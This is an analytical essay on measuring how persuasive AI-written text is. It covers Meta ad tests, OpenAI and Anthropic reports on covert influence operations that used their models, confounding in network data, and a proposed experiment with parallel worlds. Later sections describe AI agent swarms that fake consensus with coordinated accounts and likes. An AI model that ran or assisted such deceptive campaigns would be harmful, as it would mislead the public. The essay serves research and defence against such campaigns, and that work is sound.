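A test can also show the control group a placebo, which is an unrelated ad such as a charity appeal. This works only if the placebo reaches the same kind of people as the real ad, and a platform that uses an ad's content to choose its audience may show the placebo to different people. In Detroit, women made up 57.0% of those who saw a placebo ad about school attendance and 50.8% of those who saw one for a youth sports charity. The two placebos also took up about 15% of the experiment's ad views, which could otherwise have gone to the job ads.

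Burtch and colleagues found that advertisers can reduce divergent delivery by asking Meta to reach as many people as possible, instead of those likely to respond. The ads also need the same audience, budget, bids, schedule and position on the site, and each person should see an ad about once. In a test of five ads that used these settings and received over 1.8 million views, a sample of the views showed no sign of imbalance.

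Braun and Schwartz had earlier dismissed claims that the right settings could guarantee balance, calling them conjecture. The newer evidence shows that settings help a great deal, but Burtch and colleagues agree that they do not guarantee it. Only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest criteria, and a search of two years of older tests found 17 more. Outsiders can check balance only on age and gender. The advertiser also loses the system's help in finding people likely to respond, so the results may not predict how the ads would do in a normal campaign.

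**Randomisation outside the platform.** Researchers can also bypass the auction by changing which ads people see in their own browsers. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. For one random group, the extension replaced many of their ads with ads that Facebook had chosen for other people. A control group went through the same technical process but kept its own ads. The replacements reduced ad clicks by a quarter of a standard deviation, which shows that matching ads to people can affect clicks substantially.

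That experiment didn't compare AI-written ads with human-written ones, but a similar extension could randomly show either kind in the same place on the page. This method mainly requires time and people. Recruitment took six months, and participants received a $21 gift card for finishing. The extension worked only on desktop computers and couldn't replace video ads, and changes to Facebook's site sometimes caused errors.

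Few people click on ads, so a fair comparison could also need a very large sample. If 1% of people click on one ad and 1.2% on another, researchers would need about 43,000 views of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With one view per participant, that would take nearly 50 times as many people as this study recruited.

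## What reports on real influence campaigns can show

Influence operations are deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or politics by people who hide their identity or aims. An advertiser knows which ads it ran and what they cost, but investigators of influence operations have to work out such details from whatever the operators left behind. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish reports on operations that used their models. These reports describe what happened to AI-written material in the real world, but most of their evidence is about how far it spread rather than whether it persuaded anyone.

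### Six categories of spread

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. Brookings describes six categories:

| Category | Where the content has got to |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
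| 4 | Mainstream media |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people who pass it on |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

Nimmo wanted investigators to be able to compare operations as soon as they found them, often without knowing the operators' goals. Each category therefore depends on things anyone can look up, such as where a post appeared and who repeated it, rather than on whether readers' beliefs changed. Even Category Six, which comes closest to measuring an effect, includes any operation that calls for violence, whether or not anyone heeds the call.

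The scale also doesn't measure how many people a post or story reaches. A post that ten million members of one community see on one platform is in Category One, while a story on a local radio station can reach Category Four. If a celebrity shares a false story to mock it, more people see the story but fewer may believe it.

### Similar texts with very different reach

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) compares AI-written posts from the same batch, some of which received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI concluded that the use of AI was probably not decisive, and that engagement depended mainly on other factors, notably how popular the posting accounts were.

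The comparison is useful because the posts had a common origin. But the operators didn't assign posts to accounts at random, so they may have saved the best ones for their most popular accounts. Also, views measure exposure, not persuasion.

The same report describes a romance scam aimed at young Indonesian men. Targeted social media ads seem to have been a major source of engagement. The scammers' own messages suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this. Payments are much better evidence of persuasion than views, but the ads had already selected for men likely to respond, and human scammers joined in the conversations, so the income doesn't measure the model's skill.

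OpenAI described more operations later in the year, in June (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*), August (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*) and October (*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*).

| Operation | Rating | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|
| June: two China-linked campaigns on US technology policy | 1 | Most posts got little or no engagement |
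| August: a Russian campaign promoting a supposed research institute | Low 3 | Typical posts got few views, but Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
| October: Iranian social media comments | 2 | Few likes, views or replies |
| October: Iranian articles under invented bylines | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| October: a Russian front organisation in Latin America | 5 | Press coverage, fact-checks and official denials |

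The two Iranian rows come from one operation, which used ChatGPT to polish articles and to write comments. The articles rated higher because media outlets published them, which is enough for Category Four whether or not anyone finishes reading them. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*), but the articles often drew few comments or reactions (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*).

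The articles may have persuaded editors, if not readers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes Darren Linvill, who studies media forensics at Clemson University, as saying that AI made the language sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. That is plausible, but to test it, we would need to know how many pitches editors rejected and how similar pitches written without AI did. At least one persona also posted in the community section of the website Daily Kos, where staff don't review posts before publication.

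The Russian operation was the first that OpenAI had placed in Category Five, but most of its activity may have had little to do with AI-written persuasion. According to Bot Mutiny, its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. Local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, produced much of the front organisation's published material.

ChatGPT helped the operators make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt denials. In Bolivia, for example, a fake recording led the government to deny that it was about to cut off water to La Paz. The denial shows that the story had reached officials, but not how many people believed it. The recording also appeared during anti-government protests, when many people may have been ready to believe it regardless of how well the script was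 written.

NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that campaigns focused on established media seemed to reach more people than those relying on fake accounts. If reach is measured on the Breakout Scale, this is partly true by definition, because the scale puts an operation in Category Four when it appears in mainstream media.

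### A rating that came down

The operators of an influence campaign can fake evidence that it has a real audience. OpenAI (2024) placed a Russian operation called Stop News in Category Three, mainly because several websites appeared to have become its "information partners". The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later found that these partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had added their material without the websites' knowledge. OpenAI therefore lowered the rating to Category Two in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), even though the texts were as persuasive as before.

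The operation's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its videos did better. A YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had shared or cited the videos elsewhere. On TikTok, its most viewed video got 63,300 views and its least viewed got 87.

### Companies reporting on their own products

These reports matter more now that OpenAI has dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and favours monitoring models after release. But OpenAI is reporting on misuse of a product it sells, and it benefits both from finding that AI-written text made little difference and from showing that it caught a sophisticated operation.

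OpenAI was also a target in June. Fake accounts falsely claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised, and one of the two campaigns blamed AI data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI had a commercial interest in exposing both campaigns.

The ratings may still be right, and outsiders can check some of the evidence. VIGINUM's work led to the correction on Stop News. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* also describes the reach of the August operation as modest. But outsiders can't see the prompts behind public posts, so they depend on the company to say which texts its model wrote.

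The companies also see only part of each operation. They can observe people writing with their own models, but they need public sources to learn what happened next. Operators may also use other companies' models, or no AI at all. In the August case, OpenAI checked 36 articles on the supposed institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Counting every visitor to that site as a success for AI writing would therefore credit ChatGPT with the work of human academics.

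Operators' own records are no more reliable, because operators have a reason to exaggerate their success. In reports to their boss, the Russians in the October case took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

### Operators who supply their own crowd

Researchers planted the votes in the Reddit and news-site experiments and knew exactly how many they had added. Covert operators can also plant reactions, and AI makes this cheaper. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes an operation that used ChatGPT to write both posts and replies to them. The operation also generated criticism of a Taiwanese game, then an article claiming the game had received widespread backlash.

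By September 2026, influence operations using AI had become more automated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine of them and reports that operators increasingly rely on stored instructions and AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) instead of typing individual prompts. One person in Bangladesh ran a largely automated system that produced at least 300 false news stories. An operation aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition movement used a shared agent to impersonate real people.

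Two of the operations were businesses that sold influence to clients. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, each with a matching X account, and used more than 250 other accounts to comment on the sites' stories. A Turkish company built a platform that had about a thousand fake accounts and let users choose how many artificial views to give a target. One request was for a million views on a single account.

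Removing the fake accounts afterwards doesn't undo any herding they caused. Fake likes and views also make it harder to correct for exposure. Suppose 10,000 real people see a post and 500 like it, a response rate of 5%. Adding 500 fake likes doubles the apparent rate to 10%. Adding a million fake views instead cuts the apparent rate to about 0.05%, which makes the post look far less appealing than it was.

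A network of fake accounts doesn't necessarily attract a real audience. Anthropic placed both commercial operations in Category Two and found no evidence that they had spread to real communities. The content that reached the most real people went through state media outlets that already had an audience, including a radio station in the Central African Republic that broadcast it daily.

### Why spread can look like persuasion

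Even if investigators could identify and remove every fake account, they would often still find real people sharing a campaign's articles in clusters of friends and followers. This pattern isn't enough to show that people influenced one another, as Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas explain in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2011). People tend to connect with others like themselves, a tendency called homophily. If the trait that brings them together also affects what they share, connected people will share the same things even if nobody influences anybody.

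A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose people who distrust the government share an anti-government article 80% of the time in any month, and everyone else does so 10% of the time. Nothing they read changes these rates. One account attracts mostly distrustful followers:

| | Followers | Non-followers |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust the government | 90% | 20% |
| Share an article in the first month | 73% | 24% |
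| Share one in the second month, among people who shared nothing in the first | 57% | 14% |

Followers were three times as likely to share as non-followers (second row), but that does not show that the account caused the difference. A large gap remains among people who had shared nothing in the first month (last row), because followers in that group are still much more likely than non-followers to distrust the government (67% against 5%). Researchers could correct for this only by measuring the distrust itself.

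People in the same situation also behave alike. The economist Charles Manski analysed this in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). In the June campaign about data centres, for example, the operators posted their comments alongside links to genuine news about electricity prices. If residents of a town then complain about data centres, they may have read the campaign's posts, copied their neighbours or reacted to their own electricity bills.

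Manski showed that even detailed data on everyone's behaviour may not separate such causes. Suppose the number of complaints someone posts depends on three things:

own posts = b × average posts in town + c × average bill increase in town + d × own bill increase

Here b measures copying, c measures concern about neighbours' bills, and d measures concern about one's own. Averaging over the whole town gives:

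average posts = (c + d) / (1 − b) × average bill increase

The average number of posts therefore always rises in step with the average bill, and the data can't show whether people are reacting to their neighbours' posts or their neighbours' bills. For example, suppose bill increases are measured in units of $10 and d = 1. In one town, nobody copies, but people care about their neighbours' bills (b = 0, c = 1). In another, people care only about their own bills but copy half of the average neighbour's posting (b = 0.5, c = 0). In both towns, if the average bill rises by $10, someone whose own bill rises by $20 writes three posts. Manski called this the reflection problem, because it is like watching a person and their mirror image move together and trying to work out which one causes the other to move.

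The exact result depends on effects adding up in this simple way. In more complicated models, researchers can sometimes separate the causes, but only with assumptions about how people behave.

### Mistakes about who wrote what

Observers outside the AI companies usually have to guess which posts AI wrote. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* quotes Naushad UzZaman, a co-founder of Blackbird.AI, as saying that reliable detection did not exist and that detectors had led to many false accusations against students. People also struggle to identify AI writing. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) cites a study in which AI-written election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism more than half the time.

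Even a detector that is usually right can badly distort a comparison between AI and human posts. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 posts, and a detector flags 80% of those but also 10% of the 900 human posts. It flags 80 AI posts and 90 human ones, so humans wrote most of the flagged posts. If AI posts average 100 likes and human posts average 50, the flagged posts will average about 74 and the others about 51. The measured difference is then about 22 likes, less than half the real difference of 50.

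These errors can also make a difference appear where none exists. If a detector labels polished human writing as AI-written, the work of some of the best human writers counts toward AI's results. La Cava and colleagues' Reddit study used a detector, so either kind of error could have affected its comparison of AI and human scores.

OpenAI and Anthropic can largely avoid this problem for their own models by matching public posts with text their systems produced, though they may find only some of the copies. Anthropic matched one Telegram post with about 2,000 views to an operator's output, but couldn't determine how much of the Russian outlets' total output involved its model.

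### Operations that avoid attention

*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) separates the quality of AI-assisted propaganda from its effects. AI can make foreign campaigns larger and better written, but it is still unclear whether these campaigns influence public opinion. The Change.org study found a similar gap between the quality of AI-assisted petitions and their results.

Some operations don't need a large audience. Anthropic found that operators had cloned a real activist's account to talk with his contacts inside Iran, and that a model had helped write testimony for a session of the UN Human Rights Council. A few private conversations could do serious harm without leaving one platform, so they would rate low on the Breakout Scale.

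*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that try to go viral but not those that don't need wide exposure. It proposes a framework for the latter that would consider people's individual interactions with AI, how well an operation becomes part of a community, and the information built into models.

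These measures would cover harms that view counts miss, but they wouldn't isolate persuasive capability by themselves. A group might readily accept a fake account because the account never posts anything members disagree with. To find out whether the account had changed anyone's mind, researchers would need to compare its contacts with similar people who had never interacted with it.

### What a campaign nobody saw can show

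The low engagement that most of these operations got doesn't show that AI-written propaganda fails to persuade people, because a text that almost nobody read had almost no chance to persuade. If 87 people watch a video and none of them responds, the true response rate could still be as high as 3.4% (the upper limit of a 95% interval), which would produce 34,000 responses from a million viewers. Even a true rate of zero likes would not prove that viewers' opinions stayed the same, since people can change their minds without liking a video.

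Low reach can also have many causes unrelated to the text. Some of the fake X accounts in the June case had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them all. Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so its intervention may explain part of their failure. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as notable and novel rather than typical, so the proportion of failures in its report doesn't show how often such campaigns fail.

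The operators also may not have used the models' full persuasive ability. In June, some of them asked for large batches of very short comments, which leave little room for the facts and evidence that made models more persuasive in the UK experiments. None of the influence operations in Anthropic's September report used its Fable or Mythos models, so their results provide little evidence of what those models could do.

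Failed campaigns tell us more about whether fluent text can find an audience by itself. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement. With that many articles, one might expect a few lucky hits even if the average article was dull. Their absence suggests that publishing large amounts of AI-written text on obscure sites is a poor way to reach people, although Anthropic disrupted the network early and may have missed some readers. The low engagement doesn't show how many people the articles would have persuaded if they had been read.

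## A test that separates skill, amplification and luck

Measuring how persuasive an unread article is requires getting people to read it. A single experiment could measure the article's persuasiveness, how much visible popularity adds, and how much of the result is luck. It would combine the random assignment used in AI persuasion experiments with the parallel worlds used in Music Lab.

### Building the experiment

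1. The researcher picks 40 causes that few people have heard of, and counts a response only when a reader signs a petition on a separate page.
2. For each cause, an AI model writes one message and a person writes another. The 40 human writers get the same facts and length limit as the model, and a bonus for every signature. The researcher uses the first finished draft from both.
3. A computer randomly assigns each reader either to a group that sees no counts or to one of eight parallel worlds.
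4. Everyone reads ten messages on ten different causes, five by AI and five by people, in random order and without bylines. Within each group, every message gets the same number of readers.
5. In the eight worlds, each message also shows how many earlier readers in that world have signed. The pages are otherwise identical.

The messages aren't ranked, so a high count can't bring a message more readers, and the design measures only copying. To measure the effect of ranking as well, a researcher could add worlds that put the most-signed petitions at the top, as Hashemi and colleagues did with their AI agents. Some messages would then get more readers than others, so the result for those worlds should be signatures per thousand visitors, not per reader.

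### The three estimates

skill = AI response rate − human response rate, with counts hidden

amplification = the same difference with counts shown − the difference with counts hidden

luck = variance of one message's rate between worlds − variance expected from sampling alone

The following results are invented:

| | Counts hidden | Counts shown (average of eight worlds) | Gain from counts (points) |
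|---|---|---|---|
| AI messages | 12% | 18% | 6 |
| Human messages | 10% | 13% | 3 |
| AI's lead (points) | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Skill accounts for 2 points of the model's lead and amplification for 3. Someone who saw only the public counts would credit the model with all 5 points, more than twice what its texts achieve by themselves.

Amplification measured in percentage points doesn't necessarily mean that readers copied others more eagerly when AI wrote the message. If visible counts had raised every rate by half, the rates would be 18% for AI and 15% for humans, and the lead would have grown from 2 points to 3, so it makes sense to report the ratio too. Here the AI rate is 1.2 times the human rate with counts hidden and about 1.4 times with counts shown, so the counts helped the AI messages proportionally more.

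We can estimate luck from how much one AI message's response rate varies between worlds. If 200 people read the message in each of the eight worlds, its response rates might be 12%, 25%, 16%, 21%, 14%, 19%, 23% and 14%, which have a mean of 18% and a variance of 22.3. Even if nobody copied anyone, rates based on 200 readers would have a variance of 18 × 82 / 200 = 7.4. The remaining variance of 14.9 is luck, with a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points.

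Eight worlds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation due to luck for a single message. The 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 9 points, so the researcher should average the luck variance over all the messages.

### The variance model

The same quantities fit into one equation for the result of a message in one world:

result = average for its kind + lasting appeal + luck in this world + sampling error

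Lasting appeal is what stays the same for a message from world to world. If the last three terms are unrelated, their variances add up. Suppose that the lasting appeal of the AI messages has a standard deviation of 3 points when counts are visible, and that all of them have the luck and sampling error calculated above:

total variance = 9 + 14.9 + 7.4 = 31.3

Lasting differences in appeal account for only 9/31.3, or 29%, of the variation between AI messages in one world. If a message gets 30% in one world, 12 points above average, we should expect it to get about 18 + (0.29 × 12) = 21.5% in another. Averaging over eight worlds divides the last two variances by eight, which raises the share from lasting differences to 76%.

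### Counting messages and worlds as well as readers

Suppose for the moment that all messages by the same kind of author are equally persuasive, and that each person reads only one. The number of readers needed to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 12% and 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800

That is 3,800 for the AI messages and another 3,800 for the human ones, all with counts hidden.

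But messages do differ, and the researcher wants to draw conclusions about the model's writing in general. If the AI texts tested happened to be unusually good, adding readers would only make the measurement of those texts more precise. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains that the usual sample-size calculations go wrong when both people and materials vary. According to *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, ignoring one of these sources of variation can seriously bias a test.

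If V is the variance between messages of the same kind, *M* the number of messages per kind and *N* the number of readers per kind, then:

variance of the skill estimate = 2V/M + (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.90)/N

Suppose the messages' true response rates have a standard deviation of 2 points with counts hidden. The number of readers needed is then:

| Messages per kind | Readers needed per kind |
|---|---|
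| 10 | No number is enough |
| 20 | 17,800 |
| 40 | 6,300 |
| 100 | 4,600 |

With fewer than 16 messages per kind, even an unlimited number of readers can't bring the chance of detecting the gap up to 80%.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* is a good example of using many messages, because its persuasion experiment drew on a pool of 800 paragraphs. The analysis accounted for differences between readers and between propositions but not between individual paragraphs, which probably matters little with hundreds of them.

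Readings (one person reading one message) in the same world are also not independent, because early readers influence later ones and one odd start can affect thousands of readings. The invented experiment has 16,000 readings in each world, or 128,000 in all. If these were independent, the standard error of the AI's 5-point lead would be only 0.2 points. To account for this dependence, Salganik and Watts analyzed groups of several hundred people rather than individuals.

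The safe method is to calculate the AI's lead separately in each of the eight worlds and measure how much the results vary. If they range from 3 to 7 points with a standard deviation of 1.3, the standard error is 1.3/√8, or about 0.5 points, more than twice the figure that ignores copying. Adding the uncertainty from the hidden-count group gives a standard error of about 0.7 points for the amplification estimate of 3 points. Differences in quality between messages largely cancel out of this estimate because the same messages appear in both conditions.

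### Retesting a hit

An evaluator often starts with a post that has already succeeded, such as the delivery-app hoax. To retest it, the evaluator shows the text to new readers without its votes, awards and comments.

The retest needs a comparison for the hit, such as a random selection of posts on the same subject from the same forum, including posts that failed. The researcher gives each reader one post and measures what they believe or do afterwards. If the hit does no better than the ordinary posts, its text probably wasn't the main reason for its success. If it does much better, the text contributed to its success, though the retest can't measure how many of the 86,000 votes were due to the text.

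Some readers will already know a famous post. The researcher can ask them whether they recognize it, and should also ask about an invented post to detect false claims of recognition, as Salganik and colleagues did with an invented band. A post's age is a harder problem, because readers may not care about a warning of last winter's storm however well it was written. A poor retest result might therefore mean only that the post is out of date.

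The retest should also use people like those whose behavior the evaluator wants to predict, though a less suitable audience is better than none. In Salganik and Watts's song markets, hidden-count results from the wrong audience still predicted a song's success better than its actual popularity with that audience did.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

Retesting a hit still gives little evidence of how persuasive the model's messages are on average. The same problem arises when a model writes many drafts and publishes only the best.

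Suppose again that the model's messages have an average response rate of 12%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 16 drafts will have a true rate of about 15.5%. If a human writer's single draft has a rate of 10%, the AI leads by 5.5 points, and 3.5 of those come from choosing among drafts. If the human writer could also choose the best of 16 equally varied drafts, the lead would fall back to 2 points.

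In practice, nobody knows the true rates. If the operator tries each draft on 100 people and picks the one that scores highest, that draft will score nearly 19% on average in the trial, but its true rate will average only about 14%. The difference is luck, so researchers should measure the chosen draft again on new readers.

A test can use a model's first drafts to measure how it usually writes, or use drafts chosen from several candidates, like the 16 candidate replies in the Reddit experiment, to measure what a determined propagandist could achieve. Either way, researchers should report how many drafts the model wrote and who or what chose among them.

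### Is winning attention a capability too?

The hidden-count test treats votes, sharing and ranking as outside influences on a message's success, but an AI system that runs a whole campaign could produce them on purpose. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of AI agents that keep stable identities, find receptive communities and like posts to create a false impression of agreement. Such a group might test millions of small variations of a message and spread whichever did best. If the group's prose were only average, its results on the hidden-count test would not be alarming.

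The agents may need little instruction to work together. In the campaigns simulated in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), telling agents which other agents shared their goals produced almost as much coordination as letting them deliberate and vote on a plan.

Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots probably weren't yet a substantial persuasion threat to democracies, largely because it was hard to get enough people to talk to them. A system that was good at finding an audience would remove that obstacle, even if its writing were no better.

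The hidden-count measure is still worth keeping. A score that included amplification would change whenever a website changed its ranking, and in a single run it would also include luck. Much of the apparent skill at winning attention might come from money or a large stock of accounts, which someone with a simple script could use just as well. Attention also doesn't guarantee influence. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute part of this to the limits of human operators, which AI might overcome, but that is still a forecast.

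I would not settle this by choosing one score.

Running a campaign is a separate capability, which researchers can measure by treating a whole campaign as the unit. Some worlds would get texts written by AI, and others would get texts written by people. Researchers would independently assign either an AI system or a human team to decide when and where to post the texts, with the same budget and number of accounts. Other worlds would have no campaign.

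Suppose, in another invented example, that AI texts persuade 2 more people in every 100 than human texts do when people run the campaign, but 6 more when AI runs it. The hidden-count test might find only the smaller advantage, and finding the larger one would require a test of the complete system.

So far, researchers have tried something like this only with simulated people. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran campaigns among up to 100,000 artificial agents and compared each run with a matching run without the operators. The simulation records which posts each agent saw, but a preset rule determines how far the agent's beliefs move. The simulation can therefore help plan an experiment on people, but it can't show how persuasive a campaign would be.

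Google's current threshold is closer to the hidden-count test. The April 2026 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework* bases the threshold on whether a model can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model". That edition was still the newest in September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind plans to study how agentic capabilities contribute to manipulation, which could bring its tests closer to the campaign version.

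### Which effect to report

| Question | What to report |
|---|---|
| Does one model write more persuasively than another? | Direct effect |
| Could a chatbot manipulate someone in a private conversation? | Direct effect |
| How far would a public campaign move opinion on a particular site? | Total effect, with the range across worlds |
| Why did a model's posts beat human posts? | Both effects, and luck |
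| Is it safe to let an AI system run its own accounts? | Total effect of the campaign, and direct effect of its texts |

The worlds in the first experiment mix AI and human messages, so they show what happens when the two compete. To measure the total effect of replacing every human message with an AI one, the researcher has to fill some worlds entirely with AI messages and others entirely with human ones.

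Randomising individuals on one large forum is a poor substitute. Suppose half of its users get AI messages at random, and each user has 20 friends. The chance that none of a user's friends got one is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, so almost no user's behaviour shows what would happen on a forum without AI messages. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) shows that the difficulty of estimating such effects this way grows exponentially with the number of connections.

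A figure for a campaign's overall effect also needs a description of the conditions it applies to. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) points out that a programme's overall effect appeals to policymakers because it is a single number, but that it is defined only for a particular way of assigning the treatment. A campaign that reaches a tenth of a town may have a very different effect per person from one that reaches everybody.

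### Cost, consent and access

The invented experiment needs about 14,000 people: around 1,260 who read messages without counts, and 1,600 in each of the eight worlds. Salganik and Watts calculated that paying $8 to each of the 17,271 people in their three experiments would have cost about $138,000. They offered free music instead. At the same rate, this experiment would cost about $112,000, but the part without counts would cost only about $10,000. A developer who only wants to compare the writing of two models can therefore run just that part. AI agents would be cheaper than people, but most of the agents Hashemi and colleagues tested copied each other far more than people did.

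Consent is easier to obtain here than in the Reddit experiment, because people sign up. Participants in the UK persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues read a consent form saying they might talk with an AI model and got an explanation afterwards. Music Lab's participants also gave consent, although they didn't know about the parallel worlds. The counts they saw were real, so the researchers didn't have to invent any.

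Telling people that AI wrote some of the messages may not spoil the results either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read the same AI-written messages, but some were told that an AI model wrote them and others that a policy expert did. The AI label didn't make the messages less persuasive. The study used only one message for each of four policies, so the result might not hold for other kinds of text, such as a personal confession.

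Researchers can do some of this work without a platform's help. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) used a custom program to alter copies of Reddit's popular feed, changing the order of the posts and showing or hiding the vote counts. The program rotated the ten posts in each copy instead of shuffling them, so that most posts kept the same neighbours. But the copies were static images, so one participant's reaction couldn't change what the next one saw.

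*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) describes two Facebook experiments on voting. In the first, in 2010, people who saw a banner encouraging them to vote could also see posts about their friends' voting, so the researchers couldn't separate the two influences. A later experiment varied the banner and the friends' posts independently. The same approach could separate the effect of an AI-written message from the effect of its visible popularity on a real site, but only if the company that runs the site agreed to do the experiment.

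### Grading the evidence

In the table below, "random authorship" means that each reader gets an AI or a human text at random. "Repetition" covers both the number of messages and the number of separate runs.

| Evidence | Random authorship | Equal exposure | Hidden counts | Fair human comparison | Outcome measured | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One viral post | No | No | No | No | Votes and shares | None |
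| AI and human posts compared on a live site | No | No | No | Partly | Votes | Many posts, one run each |
| Parallel song markets | Not tested | No, people chose songs | In one condition | Not tested | Downloads | 48 songs, eight worlds |
| Random boosts | Not tested | No | No | Not tested | Votes, donations, signatures | Many items, one run each |
| AI persuasion experiments | Often | Yes | Yes | Varies | Attitudes, sometimes actions | Many readers, but sometimes few messages |
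| Reddit experiment | Only between kinds of AI reply | No | No | No | Deltas | About 160 posts per kind |
| AI-written ads tested on Meta | No, AI wrote them all | No | Not controlled | None | Engagement | Four audiences, one article |
| Company reports on campaigns | No | No | No | No | Mostly reach | Selected cases |
| Retest of a hit | If it includes human texts | Yes | Yes | Depends on the texts chosen | Beliefs or actions | One hit, many readers |
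| Combined test | Yes | Yes | In one group | Yes | Signatures | 80 messages, eight worlds |
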